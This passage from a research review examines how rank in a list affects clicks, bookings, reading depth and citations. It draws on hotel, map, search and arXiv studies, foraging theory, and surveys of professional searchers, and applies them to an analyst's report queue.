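Most of the evidence so far comes from people who wanted a fact or a particular page and could stop once they had it. Someone choosing a hotel has to weigh price against location and reviews, and bears the consequences of a bad choice. Someone who opens a shop's home page or a job app may not be looking for anything in particular. These people might look further down a list than web searchers, or they might barely look at it.

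### Hotels in random order

The travel site Expedia ran an experiment in which some visitors saw hotels ranked by its usual algorithm and others saw them in random order. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used the data to separate the effect of rank on which hotels people click on from its effect on which of those they then book. Clicking on a hotel in the list opens a page with more pictures and reviews.

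The dissertation behind the article, also called *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016), covers 166,036 searches between November 2012 and June 2013, with an average of 27 hotels on the first page of results. About 31 percent of the searches returned hotels in a random order, and these produced 58,501 clicks and 3,930 bookings. Checks in the article's online appendix support the randomization. The share of searches with a random order was the same throughout the day, and the hotels' average price, stars and review scores hardly changed from the top of the random lists to the bottom.

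The table compares hotels at each group of ranks with hotels at rank 21 or below on the random lists, after adjusting for hotel and trip features. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Rank | Chance of a click | Chance of a purchase after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| 6–10 | +2.7 | −0.1 |
| 11–15 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 16–20 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Rank clearly affected clicks but had no detectable effect on purchases after a click. About 6.7 percent of clicks on the random lists led to a booking, and the purchase estimate for the top five ranks was fairly precise, with a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point either way.

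On Expedia's own ranking, a click on the top hotel was 8 percentage points more likely to lead to a purchase than a click on the bottom one. Most clicks in that part of the data ended in a purchase, because Expedia had deliberately included extra searches with bookings. Without the random lists, the 8-point difference couldn't show whether a higher rank itself makes people more likely to buy. Ursu's explanation is that Expedia put the most suitable hotels at the top. Trust may also have contributed, if visitors relied on the order when it looked sensible but not when it looked random. The random lists can't rule that out, because they show how people treat rank when it carries no information.

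Ursu also tested why people click less further down. Expedia reserved ranks 5, 11, 17 and 23 for "opaque offers", which are discount ads for unnamed hotels. An offer at rank 5 pushes the fifth hotel down to rank 6 without changing its order among the hotels. People clicked on the hotel less often when an offer had pushed it down, which suggests that hotels lower on the page get fewer clicks partly because they take more effort to reach, not only because a low rank makes them look worse. But a discount may also distract people from the hotel below it. The comparison group was also small, because only about 7 percent of the random lists had no opaque offers.

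Ursu estimated the dollar value of a list position by fitting a model in which people open another hotel's page only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of opening it. Moving up one position was worth $1.92 on average, for hotels that cost about $160 a night. Earlier estimates, from lists that were not randomly ordered, were as high as $35.

The data include only searches with at least one click, so the results describe people interested enough to open something. In a companion data set from another travel site, only 23 percent of searches had any clicks.

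The comparison of purchases also has a selection problem. People who open a hotel at rank 30 may be more determined to book than those who open the one at rank 1, or the hotel at rank 30 may have looked unusually good in the list. Either would raise purchases at low ranks and could hide a modest bias in favour of hotels at the top.

In an analyst's queue, opening a report corresponds to the click, and escalating it corresponds to the purchase. If analysts behave like Expedia's visitors, a low rank makes them less likely to open a report but doesn't affect whether they escalate it once they have opened it. The office should then focus on getting analysts to open more reports, and hiding the scores would achieve little. It could test this by randomly varying the ranks of some reports and comparing the share of opened reports that analysts escalate at each rank.

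The result may not be the same for analysts. A traveller spends their own money and judges perhaps one or two hotels closely, while an analyst may dismiss hundreds of reports in a shift. The queue may also display a report's score while the analyst reads it. People who click on a hotel have already judged its price, stars and photograph, so trust could have influenced which hotels they opened even if it had no effect on what they bought.

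### Good items lose the most

Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analyzed 51,510 searches from the same Expedia experiment that showed hotels in random order. Cheaper hotels and those with broader appeal gained more clicks and bookings than other hotels from each place they moved up.

The position-based model predicts much the same pattern with a single attention curve, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that each kind of hotel needs its own. Suppose everyone examines rank 1 and half of them examine rank 10. If 20 percent of people would click a hotel when they examine it, its click rate falls by 10 percentage points when it moves from rank 1 to rank 10. If 4 percent would click it, the rate falls by 2 points. Greminger measured gains in percentage points, so appealing hotels would gain more even if attention fell in the same proportion for all hotels.

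Greminger explains the pattern by discovery, meaning that visitors at first see only a few hotels and can't choose one they haven't scrolled to. Ursu's model instead assumes that people know what the list contains and that rank affects only the effort of opening each entry. Discovery is the more natural explanation for a long queue, because an analyst doesn't know what is at rank 300. Discovery also implies that a ranking error does the most harm when it places a good item far down the list.

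### Maps, grids and rows

Attention can decline with rank only if the display reveals the order. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (Haldar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on the lodging site, which shows results both as a list and as price pins on a map. In past experiments, shuffling the top results for searches typed into the search box could reduce bookings by 8 percent. Shuffling the top results for map searches on phones didn't change bookings, which is unsurprising because a pin's place on the map depends on the property's address.

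More surprisingly, people still clicked on higher-ranked pins more often, even though rank had no effect on bookings. Presumably the algorithm gave high ranks to places that people liked anyway. Clicks can therefore fall steadily with rank even when position has no effect. Maps have their own position bias, however, because attention fades from the centre outwards.

If people divide their attention equally among the pins on a map, the chance of a booking is the average of the pins' individual chances, so weak pins lower it. Airbnb had been showing up to 18 pins. In a test with 34 million searchers in each group, removing pins with a much lower estimated chance of a booking than the best one increased bookings by 1.9 percent. Guests who booked had seen 16 percent fewer listings before clicking on the one they chose. To check whether a sparser map simply made people hurry to book, Haldar and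 colleagues removed the same number of pins at random. Bookings fell by 1.5 percent, so the gain came from removing the weaker options.

An intelligence office could similarly hide the weakest reports so that the rest get more attention. But a mistake could do more harm there than at Airbnb, which loses little by hiding a flat that one guest would have liked, because the hidden report could be the one that mattered.

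A grid of products has an order but no single path through it, so it falls between a list and a map. The eye-tracking study of health searches found that people looked at more results before clicking in a grid than in a list. Choices in a grid can still depend heavily on placement. In *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024), survey participants ordered Amazon's own-brand products 25 times when they were in their usual places and 7 times when the researchers placed them randomly. The same change made only a marginal difference for Flipkart, an Indian shopping site. These are small survey counts, but they show that a grid's effect depends on where a company places each product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that row and column also affected the choices of AI shopping agents.

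Models that assume people read from top to bottom are a poor fit for such pages. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks*, studied the home page of the Chrome Web Store, which recommends browser extensions in several stacked grids. In their model, the chance that a user examines an item depends on every position on the page and on the items there. In live tests with millions of users, recommendations trained with this model did significantly better than those trained with simpler ones. This supports the idea that neighbouring items influence attention, but such a flexible model doesn't yield a simple curve that could be applied elsewhere.

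Clicks depend on a result's size as well as its position. Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* that a search result with a video is usually taller and often gets more clicks. They suggest that such differences help explain why position corrections had disappointing results on Baidu's data.

### Recommendations and order that nobody randomized

Timee, a Japanese app for one-off shifts in shops, restaurants and warehouses, recommends jobs that workers haven't searched for. Workers save the job descriptions they like, and the app notifies them when a firm posts a shift. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that tested a new recommender on the app.

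The experiment randomly assigned recommenders to workers by region, so it doesn't show how much a job's rank affects whether workers save it. If workers save more of the jobs near the top, it may be because those jobs suit them better, as with Airbnb's map pins.

For a month in early 2026, Aomori prefecture had a new recommender while neighbouring Iwate kept the old one. Because the comparison covered only two prefectures, any other change in one of them that month could have affected the results.

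Workers in Aomori saved a larger share of the jobs the app recommended. The researchers attribute this mainly to variety, because the new recommender showed people the same job less often. If so, an item's appeal in a feed also depends on how often the reader has passed over it. Something similar could happen in a queue if unresolved reports stay near the top from one shift to the next.

*Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) reports that click rates in its shopping data fell from 16.5 percent at the first recorded position to 4 percent at the tenth, but the documentation doesn't state that products were recorded in the order shoppers saw them. The study treats the decline as consistent with a ranked list but not as proof of one. Inferring the order from the decline and then citing the decline as evidence of position bias would be circular.

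### Official figures from the Google Shopping case

In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results and demoting competing services. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when it ranks lower. According to the Commission's press release, *Antitrust* (2017), the ten ordinary results on the first page get about 95 percent of all clicks on ordinary results. The top result gets about 35 percent, and the first result on page 2 about 1 percent.

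Those shares partly reflect differences in quality between results. The European Commission therefore added that moving the first result to rank 3 reduces its clicks by about half. This is a better measure of the effect of position, although the Commission's press release doesn't include the method behind it. The evidence in the case included experiments and about 1.7 billion search queries. The effects were larger on phones, which the Commission attributed to their smaller screens.

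The case also gives some idea of what happens to traffic far below the first page. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on page 4. After Google's demotions, traffic to certain competing sites dropped suddenly, by 85 percent in the United Kingdom, up to 92 percent in Germany and 80 percent in France. The Commission found that other factors couldn't explain these drops.

In the Google Shopping case, the EU's General Court noted that users usually concentrate on the first few results, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping case* (2025) reports that the Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024 and that no further appeal is possible.

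### What makes the decline steep or shallow

Hotel shoppers' clicks decline with rank at a rate within the range researchers have found among web searchers, so shopping doesn't necessarily make the decline shallow. On Expedia's randomly ordered lists, the odds of a click were 65 percent of the rank 1 odds at rank 3 and 37 percent at rank 10. A Google result keeps half when it moves from rank 1 to rank 3. When experimenters moved the best web result to the bottom of a page of ten, it kept about 14 percent of its first clicks in Dublin and more than 60 percent in Hamburg.

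The best-supported cause of steep decline is the effort of reaching the next item. Clicks fall more sharply on phones, very few go to the second page, and in the Cornell experiment views dropped at the edge of the screen. By contrast, attention barely declined with rank among Thumbtack customers who had already opened the second page. On the longest Expedia pages, which showed nearly forty hotels without a page break, the odds of a click on the last hotel were still 18 percent of those on the first.

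A good item at the top also makes the decline steeper, as in the "myspace" searches. Expedia's figures come from random lists, which seldom start with the best hotel, so they probably understate how fast attention falls on its normal pages. The decline depends on the task too, since one correct page answers a factual question, while a shopper may want alternatives.

The amount of information in each entry may also affect how much people rely on rank, although none of these experiments tested it separately. Expedia's visitors opened an average of 1.14 hotels per search, so they must have compared hotels mostly by the prices, star ratings and review scores in the list. Web search snippets often contain less information, which makes the order a more useful guide. Similarly, analysts would probably rely more on rank in a queue that showed only titles and scores than in one that also showed the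 source, the date and a two-line summary.

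## When people stop reading a list

If people read less of a list because the next item takes effort to reach, then their stopping depth, the rank at which they leave the list, is partly a decision about whether that item is worth the effort. If we treat it as a decision, we can work out where a sensible reader would stop and compare that with where real people stop.

### Leaving one list for the next

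Biologists studied a similar decision long before web search existed. A bird feeding on a berry bush finds fewer berries as it strips the bush, and at some point it does better to move to another one. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applied the biologists' theory to people looking for information. Here a patch is a place where useful items lie close together, such as a database or, by extension, a page of search results. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) also covers information scent, the cues, such as a link's title, that people use to guess what the link leads to.

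The ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem gives the best time to leave a patch. Suppose that all lists are alike, that reading one for t minutes brings a total value of g(t), and that getting to the next list takes s minutes. The reader's average gain per minute is g(t) ÷ (s + t), and it is highest at the time t* when:

g′(t*) = g(t*) ÷ (s + t*)

The left side is the current list's rate of yield, and the right side is the average rate over all the reader's time, including the time between lists. A reader should leave a list once another minute on it would yield less than an average minute. If lists differ in quality, the reader should stay longer with the better ones and leave each list when its rate of yield has dropped to the same level.

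Pirolli and Card used the theorem to work out how ranking would affect people using Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large document collection into groups and listed the titles in each group in no useful order. Useful titles would then turn up at a steady rate, so if a group was worth reading at all, it was worth reading to the end. If the program put the titles most likely to be useful first, the rate would start high and fall. People would find more useful titles per minute and spend less time on each group, and improving the order further would shorten that time again. On this account, a good ranking should make attention fall with rank.

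The theory also covers which items to skip. It ranks items by profitability, the expected gain divided by the time an item takes, so the best reading order depends on length as well as relevance. A half-hour recording with a 60 percent chance of being useful yields 0.02 useful items per minute, while a one-minute message with a 10 percent chance yields 0.1. An analyst who skips the recording at the top of a queue to read short messages further down may be using the time well, unless a useful recording would be worth much more than a useful message.

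Pirolli and Card used the theory to describe what it would benefit people to do, without claiming that people do these calculations. They expected people with limited knowledge to settle for what is good enough.

### How far down it pays to read

The more a useful item is worth, the further down a list it makes sense to read. In an invented example, the item at rank 1 has a 0.5 chance of being useful, and that chance is multiplied by 0.6 at each rank after that. Reading an item takes a minute, which the reader could spend on other work worth 1 point. Reading the next item is worthwhile as long as its chance of being useful, multiplied by the value of a useful item in points, is more than 1.

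| Rank | Chance of being useful | Expected value if a useful item is worth 10 | Expected value if it is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 3.00 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 1.80 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 1.08 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0.039 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0.023 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

If a useful item is worth 10, the reader stops after rank 4. On a long list, this leaves about 13 percent of the useful items unread, but finding them would take more effort than they are worth. If a useful item is worth 100, the reader stops after rank 8 and leaves less than 2 percent of the useful items unread.

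Raising the stakes tenfold only doubles the depth here, because the chance of finding anything falls so quickly. Another tenfold rise would take the reader to rank 13. If the chance fell by only 1 percent per rank, each tenfold rise would add about 229 ranks. The extra depth that higher stakes justify depends heavily on how sharply the ranking separates good items from bad ones.

The best stopping point changes if the reader can switch to another list of the same kind. By the marginal value theorem, the reader should then leave after rank 1 if a new list takes half a minute to reach, after rank 2 if it takes one minute, and after rank 4 if it takes ten. The value of a useful item doesn't affect these stopping points, because it raises the yield of every list equally. Higher stakes justify reading further down a list only if they are higher for that list than for others, or if the reader can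 take time from less important work.

### Experiments on stopping

Wu, Kelly and Sud (2014), in *Using Information Scent and Need for Cognition to Understand Online Search Behavior*, varied how many useful results a page held and where they were. They analysed the searches of 47 university staff members, who each did six open-ended tasks, such as researching ways to remove a tattoo. Participants wrote their own queries, but the first three in each task always returned pages that the researchers had prepared, and no participant said they suspected this. The snippets on these pages made it clear which results were useful.

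The table shows what people did with each kind of page, as percentages of queries. The last three columns show what they did next, whether or not they had clicked anything.

| Ranks of the useful results | Clicked nothing | Typed a new query | Went to page 2 | Ended the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 78 | 21 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 13 | 72 | 17 | 10 |
| 1–5 | 2 | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| 1, 2, 5 and 8 | 10 | 53 | 23 | 23 |
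| 1–4 | 12 | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| 4–7 | 20 | 66 | 19 | 14 |

People spent longer on lists with more useful results, as the theorem predicts. They spent an average of 62 seconds on a query's results when the first page had one useful result, 102 seconds when it had three and 128 seconds when it had five. They also clicked further down, but this is weaker evidence because the extra useful results were further down.

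Most surprisingly, 42 percent clicked nothing when the only useful result was at rank 1. Someone who judged results one at a time, as in the cascade model, would have clicked it. These people almost never ended the task at that point, so they had seldom found enough already. They had probably glanced at the results below, decided that the query had failed and written a better one. One participant pointed at the useless results and said they were a sign that a new strategy was needed.

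People also left more often when the first results were poor. When four useful results began at rank 4, 20 percent of queries ended without a click, compared with 10 to 12 percent when four useful results began at rank 1. The 20 percent rate was slightly higher than the rate for pages with only three useful results, all at the top. Leaving after three bad results is reasonable on an ordinary search engine, where the rest are usually no better, but on these pages the useful results came next.

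About a fifth of people went on to page 2, however good the first page was. The team had expected more people to continue when the first page was good, because they would treat it as a sample of the whole set of results. Two opposite effects may have cancelled out, because people who found five useful results had more reason to expect others but less need for them. In interviews, people who had gone on to page 2 often said that the first page looked good but hadn't given them enough.

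People also differed in how much effort they thought it took to look at page 2. Some told the researchers that a new search was easier, while others said page 2 was "just a click, why not?" People who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, went to later pages less often (a correlation of −0.33), perhaps because they minded thinking of a new query less. Stopping early is therefore not a sign of laziness, at least among people who can search again.

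People can get a new list by entering a new query, so they should read further down the current list when querying takes more effort. Wu and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Azzopardi, Kelly and Brennan that found this. People whose search page made queries slower to enter submitted fewer of them and went deeper into the results. This is the best evidence here that the effort of querying affects when people stop reading, because the experimenters changed that effort directly.

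Some people stopped for reasons that had little to do with their rate of gain. A few of Wu and colleagues' participants stopped once they had a set number of useful pages, three or four for some and five or six for others. This is sensible if a task needs only so much material, but the marginal value theorem doesn't describe it, because the theorem assumes that every further find is worth having. Participants also said they look further when shopping because they don't want to miss a bargain. This fits the invented example, but it is self-reported.

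### A reader who judges the list while reading it

The original patch model assumes, among other things, that the forager is completely informed (Stephens, 1988, *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*). But someone who opens a new list of search results doesn't know how good it is, and finds out only by reading it.

Ma's model describes a reader who can stop at any time and take either the best item found so far or an outside option, such as asking a colleague. Looking at an item takes a fixed amount of effort and reveals how relevant the item is. It also gives the reader information about the rest of the list, because a good item is evidence that the others are good too. Reading from the top down is the best order because every item takes the same effort and the reader learns as much about the list from any one item as from any other, but higher items are likely to be better.

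The best policy is what Ma calls a standout rule. The reader stops when:

best option so far − estimated average quality of the list ≥ the margin required at that rank

An item rated 8 out of 10 is a good reason to stop if the list's items seem to average 4, but a weaker one if they seem to average 7, because something better may well come next. In Ma's model, the margin above the average needed to stop generally shrinks further down the list, because the remaining items are likely to be worse and the reader has less to learn about the list. The margin also depends on the effort of looking at each item. In two of Ma's simulations that differed only in this effort, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.03 raised the average number of items viewed from 2.2 to 3.7 out of ten.

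Under the rule, a reader can stop at rank 1 for three reasons, which Ma calls trust, commit and cut losses. Suppose a reader expects the items on a list to average 4, has an outside option worth 5, and requires a margin of 2 to stop. For simple arithmetic, suppose also that the reader's estimate of the average moves halfway towards the first item's rating.

| First item | New estimate of the average | Best option so far | Lead | Decision |
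|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.5 | 9, the item | 2.5 | Stop (commit) |
| 6 | 5 | 6, the item | 1 | Read on |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5, the outside option | 2.5 | Stop (cut losses) |

The reader commits to a first item rated 9, but concludes from a first item rated 1 that the list is poor and leaves it. Trust is different because the reader would stop after the first item whatever its rating. In this example the lead is always at least 0.5, so a reader who requires a margin of 0.5 or less always stops after the first item. The required margin can be that small when the ranking is so informative that the second item is very unlikely to beat the first.

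Trust in Ma's sense differs from trust bias because it is a reason not to look further. Ma's readers see each item's true relevance and have no trust bias, but their attention still falls with rank.

In all three cases, a log of stopping depths shows only that the reader looked once and then stopped. A record of what the reader finally chose, such as a purchase, would help distinguish satisfied readers from disappointed ones. For the same reason, an office can't tell from a short reading session whether the queue worked well.

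The model also predicts that a middling first item will keep people reading more often than either an excellent or a terrible one. In the cascade model and its relatives, a better item can only make people more likely to stop. Ma points out that a company could test this prediction on ordinary logs if it had some measure of each item's relevance, but Ma did not run the test. Wu and colleagues' results are only suggestive, since a poor start made some people leave while most kept reading.

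The rule also explains why better rankings produce fewer observations of lower-ranked items. They make people more confident that rank 1 is the best item, so people stop through trust more often, and they put better items there, so people commit more often. Ma proves that, as long as the first look is worth taking, everyone stops at rank 1 once the ranking is good enough, even if it is imperfect.

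According to a review of logs that Wu and colleagues cite, the share of searchers on American search engines who viewed only the first page of results rose from 29 percent in 1997 to 73 percent in 2002. Search engines improved in those years, so the rise is consistent with people reading less as rankings improve. It is a loose test, though, because the search engines' users and what they searched for also changed.

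Even readers who follow the rule miss good items. In Ma's main simulation, where the ranking was weak, readers looked at an average of 6.3 of the ten items. In 26 percent of sessions, they never saw the item with the highest expected relevance.

Ma's test on Baidu's logs used stopping depths from 1.4 million search sessions. Ma trained the ranking program to find relevance scores that would make those depths likely if people followed the standout rule, then compared its rankings with experts' grades for 6,985 queries. On a standard measure that gives more credit for relevant results near the top, the program scored 9.10, while one that learned from clicks in the same sessions scored 7.60. BM25, an old formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query, scored 9.54 without learning from users.

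The test is weak evidence that people follow the standout rule. Ma compared the rankings with experts' opinions but didn't compare the predicted stopping points with the actual ones, and a different account of stopping might have produced equally good rankings. The logs record how long each result was on the screen, but not whether anyone read it. The model also treats looking at an item as all or nothing, whereas people learn a lot from a snippet before they open a page.

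### When stopping early is a mistake

A careful reader's attention would also fall steeply down a good ranking, so a steep fall is not in itself evidence that people are reading badly. But bad reading is easy to excuse, because nearly any stopping depth can be justified by assuming a suitable effort and value for reading further. To show that readers are making a mistake, a researcher has to measure the effort and value separately, or change one of them and see whether people respond.

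A good test would be to raise the stakes on one list and change nothing else, provided people knew the stakes had risen and had time to read on. In the invented example, a reader who still stopped after rank 4 when a useful item was worth 100 points would be giving up finds worth 6.5, 3.9, 2.3 and 1.4 points to save a minute on each. None of the experiments described here ran this test.

Another test is to make the ranking worse. If the order carries no information, an unread item at rank 30 is as promising as one at rank 3, so anyone who has good reason to read the third item and still needs more should usually keep reading. The students who saw reversed pages looked further down, which suggests that people adjust to some extent. Those who missed the best result at the bottom had no warning that the order was wrong, so it would be harsh to call them irrational. It would be fairer to say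 that of someone who had worked with a poor ranking for months and still stopped at the same rank every day.

The most practical way to test whether people stopped in the right place is to read some of what they left unread. Suppose an analyst splits a shift between two queues and reads the first 200 items in each. A colleague then reads the next fifty in each and finds five worth escalating in the first queue and none in the second. If the items take equally long to read and matter equally, the analyst should have spent more time on the first queue and less on the second. The comparison has to use items near the stopping points, because the top of a ranked queue is nearly always better than the rest, which makes the average quality of everything the analyst read a poor guide.

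People may also stop because they misjudge how much they have found. Wu and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly in which people who stopped searching believed they had found most of the relevant information, but had missed a large part of it. They may have been right to stop given what they believed, so they needed a better estimate of how much was left rather than advice to weigh the effort of continuing more carefully.

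A reader can also stop at a sensible point and still leave an organisation worse off, because the reader saves the time but someone else may be harmed by a missed report. Everyone who uses the same ranking tends to stop in roughly the same region, so the items below it may go unread. An office could assign a few randomly chosen low-ranked items to each shift. Individual analysts might get little from reading them, but the office would learn what its ranking gets wrong.

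## Professional searchers and expert readers

Some readers can't decide how much it is acceptable to miss. A patent searcher who overlooks an earlier invention may expose a client to a lawsuit, and a librarian who misses a clinical trial may leave a hospital with a bad guideline. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), an overview of specialist search, describes patent and case-law searches that last hours or days and can have legal repercussions if the searcher misses a relevant document. These searchers should read much further than someone looking up a fact if people stop early because they gain little by reading on, but they should still favour the top if people do so out of habit with any list.

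Most evidence about professional searchers comes from surveys in which they describe their own habits. The evidence about scientists reading lists of papers in their own fields includes records of what they downloaded, cited and offered to review.

### What professional searchers say they do

Russell-Rose, Chamberlain and Azzopardi, in *Information Retrieval in the Workplace*, surveyed 108 legal researchers, 64 recruiters and 107 health information professionals, many of them librarians who search the medical literature for reviews. They compared the answers with those from a 2010 survey of 81 patent analysts by Joho and colleagues. The table gives the median self-reported answers.

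| | Legal | Recruitment | Health | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per search task | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Queries per task | 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Results examined | 21 | 30 | 175 | 100 |
| Minutes per result | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The Cornell students viewed about three results per page and typed about two queries per question. Even the lawyers say they look at several times as many results, and the health searchers report looking further down the list than users did in any of the web studies.

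Respondents gave these rough estimates from memory, and the figures don't all fit together. Examining 21 results for five minutes each would take a lawyer 105 minutes, but the typical lawyer reported finishing the task in about 20. Some respondents probably counted only the time they spent on the query. Professionals also have a reason to describe themselves as thorough, and those who answer surveys on professional mailing lists may be keener than their colleagues.

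*Expert Search Strategies* (Russell-Rose and Chamberlain, 2017) reports more answers from what appear to be the same 107 health searchers. The typical respondent examined ten results in the smallest tasks and 850 in the largest, and would have preferred 100 to read instead of the usual 175. When asked how they go through the results, 54 percent said they start with the one that looks most relevant, and 23 percent said they take the first. Someone who intends to read all 175 can start anywhere, so these answers don't show whether the last fifty get as much care as the first fifty.

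Patent office records supplement the surveys. In Japan, examiners commission part of their searching from registered organisations, whose reports become public. Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, collected 38,397 of these reports. The median report contains about ten lines of queries, somewhat fewer than the 15 that patent analysts reported. In a sample of 356 reports, about two-thirds of the lines subtract an earlier set of results, presumably so that the searcher doesn't read the same documents twice. The reports list each query, the number of documents it found and the documents the searcher cited, but not how many others the searcher read.

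### Why they prefer sets to rankings

All four professions rated Boolean logic the most important feature for writing a good query. A Boolean query joins words with AND, OR and NOT, and every document either matches it or doesn't. A search for (trawler OR "fishing vessel") AND Lagos returns all the matching reports and no others, and the software may list them by date or in any other order.

Patent analysts and health searchers rated relevance ranking the least important of the query features. Russell-Rose and colleagues suggest that the benefits of ranking may not make up for its lack of transparency and repeatability. An auditor can rerun a Boolean query and see why it returned each document, but it is hard to explain to a client why a program ranked a document 180th. The researchers' explanation is an interpretation, since the survey asked how important each feature was, not whether people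 trusted it. Ranking still scored above neutral on average, so the researchers' word "ambivalence" fits better than "distrust". Lawyers and recruiters rated ranking higher than patent analysts and health searchers did.

Searchers who merge results from several databases also have less reason to care about rank, because they have no single ranking to follow. In *Information search in a professional context* (2019), which collected search tasks mostly from librarians and information specialists, the median task needed three different search systems, and some needed more than eight.

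A Boolean searcher still has to limit the reading, but does so before starting. If a query returns 4,000 documents, the searcher adds conditions until the set is small enough to read in full. Position may then matter little within the set, but documents outside it are never read. If the query specifies "trawler", a report that only says "boat" won't appear, no matter how thoroughly the searcher reads the results. Faulty queries are common enough to matter. A study that Russell-Rose and Chamberlain cite found errors in as many as 90 percent of published search strategies.

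The surveys date from 2010 to 2017, before language models could write queries or summarize results, so current habits may differ. Kawano and colleagues aim to train language models to narrow Boolean searches using feedback from the results. Such a tool would automate part of the Boolean method without replacing it with a ranking, and the searcher would still have to decide how much of the final set to read.

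### One good answer or nearly all of them

Researchers measure the results of a search by precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search retrieved. A recruiter who needs five good candidates by Friday cares mostly about precision and loses little by missing a sixth. A librarian collecting every trial of a drug needs high recall, because the missing trials may be the ones in which the drug failed.

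The two aims require different depths of reading, even with a good ranking. Suppose a list of 1,000 documents contains 20 relevant ones. Ten are scattered among the first 50, five more lie between ranks 51 and 200, and the last five are spread at random over the remaining 800. A reader who needs one relevant document will find it at about rank 5 on average. One who needs 15 has to read most of the way to rank 200, and one who needs 19 has to read to about rank 734. Readers don't know that there are 20, so those who want nearly all of them also have trouble knowing when to stop.

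The survey answers broadly follow this division. Lawyers and recruiters said they examine 20 or 30 results, and health searchers said 175. Patent analysts fall in between, perhaps because patent work includes both kinds of task. To show that a patent is invalid, a searcher may need only one earlier document that describes the invention, and can stop after finding it. A searcher needs a long search to justify concluding that no such document exists.

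### Economists reading a weekly email

List order influenced which papers economists read, even though their expertise might help them recognize a good paper from its title and abstract. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emailed economists a weekly list of new working papers in an order unrelated to quality. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg and colleagues, 2017) found that the paper at the top was about 30 percent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited.

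Differences in quality can't explain why readers favoured the first paper. Feenberg and colleagues think the best explanation is that busy people skim, looking at only the first few entries. Some readers may instead have assumed that the NBER put its best paper first. Views and downloads alone can't rule this out, but readers would have had to keep assuming it despite seeing evidence against it week after week.

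### Physicists reading the day's papers

Every weekday, arXiv announces new papers in roughly the order they arrived. Papers submitted after 4 p.m. New York time go into the next day's list, so one submitted at 4:01 has a good chance of coming first. In *The Importance of Being First*, Dietrich (2007) found that astrophysics papers at or near the top of the list received significantly more citations than those further down, and proposed three explanations. More people might see the top papers, authors might time their best work to land there, or the deadline might favour Americans, who were already cited more.

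The timing of submissions separates the first two explanations. Dietrich (2008) used arXiv's server logs and limited the comparison to papers by authors in North and South America, which also removed most of the geographical difference. After the extremes were trimmed, papers in the top three places that had arrived within five minutes of the deadline averaged 34.4 citations. Those that had arrived more than an hour and a half after the deadline, and so probably reached the top by chance, averaged 26.2. Papers near rank 28 averaged 22.0. Authors evidently promoted their better work, but an accidental place at the top still brought about 19 percent more citations than a place near rank 28.

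Haque and Ginsparg (2009) repeated the comparison with different statistics and added two fields, high-energy theory and high-energy phenomenology (the branch of particle physics closer to experiments). Their citation data cover about 45,000 papers from 2002 to 2004. The table shows how far the median paper at rank 1 exceeded the median paper lower down.

| | Astrophysics | High-energy theory | High-energy phenomenology |
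|---|---|---|---|
| Average papers per list | 30 | 13 | 16 |
| Citations, all papers at rank 1 | +83% | +50% | +100% |
| Citations, accidental only | +44% | +38% | +71% |
| Early downloads, all papers at rank 1 | +82% | +61% | +58% |
| Early downloads, accidental only | +53% | +44% | +46% |

The order of one day's arXiv listing was still visible in citations years later, even though arXiv keeps no trace of that order afterwards. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers produce a few early citations, which lead to more. Downloads are therefore a better guide to attention than citations, which also reflect what other scientists have already cited.

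The accidental papers were not placed at random. A paper that arrives hours after the deadline can come first only if few authors have rushed to submit that day, so it may also have faced weaker competition. Geography might also explain the difference in citations, because papers from Asia tended to land in the middle of the list and received fewer citations overall. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, tested this explanation and rejected it. In phenomenology, accidental first papers had higher median citations than middle ones among both European authors (12 against 6) and North American authors (14 against 8). In high-energy theory, however, the North American medians were nearly equal, at 12 and 11, so the evidence against the geographic explanation is weaker there.

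Trust in the list's order is also harder to rule out as an explanation here than in the NBER email. Astrophysics papers that authors had rushed to submit after the deadline had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for the rest, so the top of the list did contain better work. A physicist who had noticed this might have expected more of any paper listed first, even one that was there by luck.

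Physicists' attention seems to have declined less steeply down the list than web users' did. By the table's figures, a paper far down the list got about two-thirds as many early downloads as one listed first by accident. On Expedia's random lists, the odds of a click at rank 10 were 37 percent of those at rank 1. But arXiv's counts cover the first 10 to 25 days and include downloads by people who found the paper through a search or a colleague, so they understate the decline among people who read the list.

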